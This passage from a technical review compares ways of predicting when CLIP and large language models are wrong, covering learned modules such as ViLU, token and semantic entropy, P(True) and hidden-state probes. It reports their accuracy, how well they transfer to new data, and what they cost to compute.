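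Most of the improvement over the ConfidNet-style module on ImageNet came from giving the module CLIP's predicted class. That raised failure AUROC from 78.7% to 88.8%, and the cross-attention layer added another 0.7 points. On the CC12M captions, giving the module the predicted caption raised its AUROC only to 88.9%, level with softmax response. The cross-attention layer mattered much more there because it was the module's only source of information about the competing captions.

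The right/wrong target also beat loss prediction on ImageNet, by 88.6% to 84.8% before weighting. Corbière and colleagues, however, had found that a graded target worked better than a right/wrong one. Their classifiers made few training errors, whereas CLIP makes many, so ViLU may not need the extra detail of a graded target.

ViLU's advantage was smaller where the built-in score was better. On ImageNet, it gained 8.7 points with the smallest CLIP model and 4.5 points with a large version of SigLIP, a later image-text model. The softmax response of that SigLIP version already reached 86.8%.

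### The same labels could train the classifier

For the classification results, ViLU trained on labelled images from each dataset, while CLIP's softmax response used none. ViLU needed about 2.5% of ImageNet's training set, or roughly 32,000 labelled images (32 per class), to outperform softmax response. The same labels could also be used to train an ordinary classifier on CLIP's embeddings. The comparison doesn't include such a classifier, so it doesn't show whether the labels are more useful for predicting CLIP's errors or for training a more accurate classifier.

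The choice matters most where CLIP is weak. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP is right only 35.8% of the time, so even with a perfect confidence score, it could answer on only about a third of the images without making errors. A more accurate classifier would raise that limit.

ViLU is easier to justify when the classifier cannot be changed or the list of classes keeps changing. The caption tests have no fixed set of classes to train a classifier on, and ViLU still improved failure AUROC by 5.6 to 7.5 points.

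### ViLU on datasets it did not train on

To test transfer, Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on the CC12M captions and applied it to 12 of the classification datasets. They measured the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which is lower when the scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap less. The average was 70.5% for softmax response, 68.6% for ViLU and 89.1% for the ConfidNet-style module. ViLU's average lead over softmax response was therefore only 1.9 points, compared with about 40 points on the datasets it had trained on.

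Even the remaining 1.9 points need some qualification. Lafon and colleagues write that ViLU beat softmax response on all 12 datasets, but their figures show it behind on four, including Stanford Cars (84.1% against 73.4%). This version of ViLU also took softmax response as an extra input.

Training ViLU on a mixture of all 12 datasets lowered its average to 63.1%, but it did worse than softmax response on five of them. On Oxford Pets, its rate was 72.1%, against 59.9% for softmax response.

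A change in image style was easier to correct for. A ViLU module trained on ImageNet photographs did slightly worse than softmax response (73.1% against 70.9%) on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes. Fine-tuning it on five labelled drawings per class lowered its rate to 54.4%.

### Scoring a written answer

A language model's answer can be a sentence or a page of reasoning, so it has no single softmax response to threshold. The usual confidence scores fall into four groups.

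**Token probability** combines the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, for example by averaging the entropy at each step. This takes no extra computation, but it partly measures uncertainty about wording. Even when the model assigns a high probability to one answer, it may divide that probability among several ways of phrasing it.

**Agreement among sampled answers** avoids this by asking the model the same question several times. The simplest version is the share of samples that match the model's main answer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) includes it as a baseline. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning. The score is $-\sum_m q_m \log q_m$, where $q_m$ is the share of samples in group $m$, and higher values mean lower confidence. Ten samples split seven to three between two meanings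 score 0.61, and ten that all agree score 0. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore gets the highest possible confidence.

**Stated confidence** comes from asking the model to give a percentage or to judge its own answer. The second method, P(True), shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. The percentage a model gives depends on how the question is phrased, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks try only one phrasing.

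**A probe** is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations (its hidden state). The simplest is a logistic regression, $c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state, trained on earlier answers labeled right or wrong. Probes are the language-model counterpart of ConfidNet's dense layers.

### Early results, 2022 and 2024

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. P(True) separated right from wrong answers better as the models grew. On short-answer tasks, it also improved when the prompt showed several other sampled answers for comparison.

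Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor called P(IK), for "I know", that estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each training question, marked them right or wrong, and fine-tuned the whole model together with a new output for the prediction. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing questions the model usually got right from the others.

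| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.4% | 75.2% |

The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so neither training set included GSM8K. Training on trivia alone generalized well to arithmetic but poorly to everything else. Adding the other three training tasks improved results even on GSM8K.

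Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared learned predictors with the other scores on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained the predictors on about 20,000 graded answers from other benchmarks and tested them on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, both as multiple choice and with the answer options removed.

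A probe on the frozen model beat the untrained scores on multiple choice but did less well on open questions. Also fine-tuning the model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, gave the best results on open questions. About 1,000 graded answers were enough for this approach to beat the simpler scores. Agreement among ten samples gave well-calibrated confidence but separated right from wrong answers poorly, while the model's stated confidence separated them better but was less well calibrated.

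The frozen probe also transferred badly from multiple choice to open questions. The fine-tuned version did much better. Trained only on multiple choice, it beat a frozen probe trained on open questions.

Kapoor and colleagues then tested what the predictors had learned by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones but keeping the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. The fine-tuned predictor got worse, but still matched the frozen probe. This suggests that such predictors work in good part by recognizing difficult topics. Mistral 7B also predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B itself did, so a predictor does not need access to the answering model's own activations.

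*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from early in the reasoning add little to predicting which questions a model will get wrong, once question difficulty is taken into account. They can still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Reasoning models on the same questions

Models now often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) tested confidence scores on three such models: Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (27 billion) and Magistral 1.1. It used 1,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro (exam subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) and TriviaQA.

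Feature-Gaps, the supervised method in the main comparison, runs the finished answer through the model twice more, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. It measures the difference between the hidden states from these two runs along a direction fitted on 256 labelled answers per benchmark, and uses another 256 to choose its settings. All figures below are averages over models and benchmarks. The middle column compares only answers of similar length.

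| Score | Failure AUROC | Failure AUROC, similar lengths | AURC × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 68.6% | 52.4% | 18.0 |
| Average token entropy | 67.3% | 65.8% | 18.2 |
| P(True) | 56.7% | 55.6% | 23.3 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 67.8% | 66.0% | 17.2 |
| Feature-Gaps, 512 labels | 68.8% | 63.3% | 16.6 |
| U-Lens | 71.1% | 69.2% | 16.2 |

Counting tokens did about as well as the supervised method, because these models write more when they are going wrong. Among answers of similar length, Feature-Gaps did worse than average token entropy, which means much of its signal came from length. Braun and colleagues treat length as a shortcut to control for, but a system that only has to decide when to abstain can use it, so the first and last columns matter more for that purpose.

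Braun and colleagues propose U-Lens, a score that uses hidden states but no correctness labels. It finds the directions in the hidden state that make the model more likely to produce words expressing doubt or certainty. It then measures how far the state at the end of the reasoning points towards doubt, and multiplies the result by the average token entropy. They report that U-Lens transfers to other benchmarks more reliably than supervised methods do.

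Averaged scores can become less informative as responses get longer. Braun and colleagues inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on) before fixed answers to simple questions. The predictable filler lowered average entropy towards the same value for every question. A long stretch of routine reasoning could hide a doubtful step in the same way.

Results on other tasks are mixed. On DiffuCoder, a model that writes code, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for a probe and 0.838 for token entropy. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677, lower than the 0.703 for the probability the model assigned to the code it wrote.

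### Probes at home and away

Probes do much better on short factual answers. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using seven datasets. Three datasets have short-answer questions, two have yes-or-no questions, and two have multiple-choice questions. They trained each probe on about 800 labelled answers, though 128 to 256 gave most of the benefit.

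The table gives failure AUROC for probes with different inputs. The first column shows the average across all five models, and the other two show results for Qwen-3-8B. A "new format" means, for example, training on trivia questions and testing on multiple choice.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over layers and tokens | 82.8% | 79.7% | 64.0% |
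| Hidden state, last layer and token | 81.9% | 79.2% | 60.3% |
| Attention to the question versus the answer so far | 82.4% | 82.1% | 54.7% |
| Disagreement between layers, plus entropy | 75.6% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| Average highest token probability | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

On familiar data, the hidden state contained far more information about errors than token probability did. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found that hidden-state probes performed at the same level in other tests, with an average AUROC of 0.868. Moving to a new dataset in the same format lowered performance by only a few points, but moving to a new format removed most of the advantage over token probability.

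The input that transferred best consists of three numbers: two measures of how much the model's layers disagree, and the average token entropy. A linear probe on them fits only four constants, so it is close to a tuned post-hoc score. Even so, the fitted constants can be wrong. Srey and colleagues found that probes on a single measure of disagreement sometimes learned opposite signs on different datasets, much as the saliency measure had the wrong sign in Hanoi. On another model, Gemma-3-12B, the ranking of the inputs changed considerably.

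*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that small non-linear probes trained only on TriviaQA transferred better than linear ones in five of six tests. Their AUROC was still only 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, two other sets of factual questions.

### From exam questions to paragraphs

Users often want a whole paragraph, in which some claims are right and others wrong. Srey and colleagues had three models write about people, books, cities, inventions and other subjects. Two other language models processed the texts, one splitting them into single claims and the other checking the claims. Srey and colleagues trained one set of probes on 256 claims from biographies and another on about 7,000 answers from the seven benchmarks. Each cell below gives failure AUROC on biographies before the slash and the average over eight other sets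 of claims after it.

| Score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, untrained | 66.9 / 68.2 | 69.1 / 60.6 | 75.6 / 66.2 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 71.9 / 66.8 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 69.2 / 63.4 |
| Hidden-state probe, biographies | 78.2 / 62.0 | 74.1 / 59.4 | 66.1 / 56.2 |
| Hidden-state probe, benchmarks | 54.9 / 57.7 | 55.8 / 58.7 | 55.1 / 55.1 |
| Layer disagreement and entropy, benchmarks | 67.3 / 68.1 | 71.0 / 59.1 | 77.5 / 66.0 |

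Of these scores, the hidden-state probe trained on biographies did best on biographies for two of the three models, but on the other subjects it did worse than plain token entropy for all three. The hidden-state probe trained on benchmark questions was only slightly better than chance, even though it was trained on many more labels.

Training on layer disagreement and entropy avoided that collapse, but across the other subjects the result was no better than entropy alone. The best choice for an unfamiliar subject in this comparison is therefore token entropy or semantic entropy. Token entropy requires no model runs beyond the one that generates the answer.

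### One pass or many

A linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama-3.1-8B multiplies 4,096 numbers by 4,096 weights and adds the products. The model does about two million times as much arithmetic to produce a single token. A probe can save computation if it reads the hidden state before the answer begins, as in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), because the system can then abstain without generating anything.

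Semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten extra answers. Comparing every pair in both directions can take another 90 passes through a smaller model that judges whether one answer implies the other. This may be acceptable for short answers, but the reasoning models in Braun and colleagues' study could write up to 65,536 tokens per response, and ten more responses raised failure AUROC by only half a point over average token entropy.

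P(True) requires one more pass over the question and answer. Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned predictor also needs a second pass, because it predicts correctness using added weights that are not used to generate the answer. Training it took roughly one to three GPU-days (days of computing on a single graphics processor), whereas a linear probe trains almost instantly once the hidden states are saved.

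Probes require access to a model's hidden states, which companies that sell their models through an interface generally don't provide. Srey and colleagues avoided this requirement by passing the finished text through a smaller open model and applying the probe to that model's hidden states. For text generated by Qwen-3-8B, the best probes on the smaller Qwen-3-4B did about as well as those on the original model.

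Correctness labels also take work to produce, although language models can now supply many of them. On short answers, an automatic judge agreed with a human in 94% to 98% of cases, while the older method of matching words against a reference answer agreed in as few as 32%. But the same judge marked every claim about books in a validation sample as true, and a failure predictor trained on labels like these would have no errors to learn from.

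### Why a learned predictor has better odds here

Pretrained models make enough mistakes on new tasks to ease the shortage of training errors that limited ConfidNet. CLIP misclassified 37% of images on average across Lafon and colleagues' 13 datasets. The language models in Braun and colleagues' study answered about 20% to 35% of questions incorrectly, so 256 labelled answers would contain at least 50 errors.

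The built-in score is also a weaker measure of correctness in these models. CLIP's temperature was set for matching images to captions, and a language model's token probabilities depend on wording as well as on facts. Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, also left the probabilities badly calibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tasks, so that problem alone did not require a learned predictor. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

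As models improve, errors will become less plentiful, which will weaken the case for learned correctness predictors that relies on having many of them. At 98% accuracy, 256 labelled answers would contain about five errors, and someone would have to grade about 2,500 answers to collect 50 errors.
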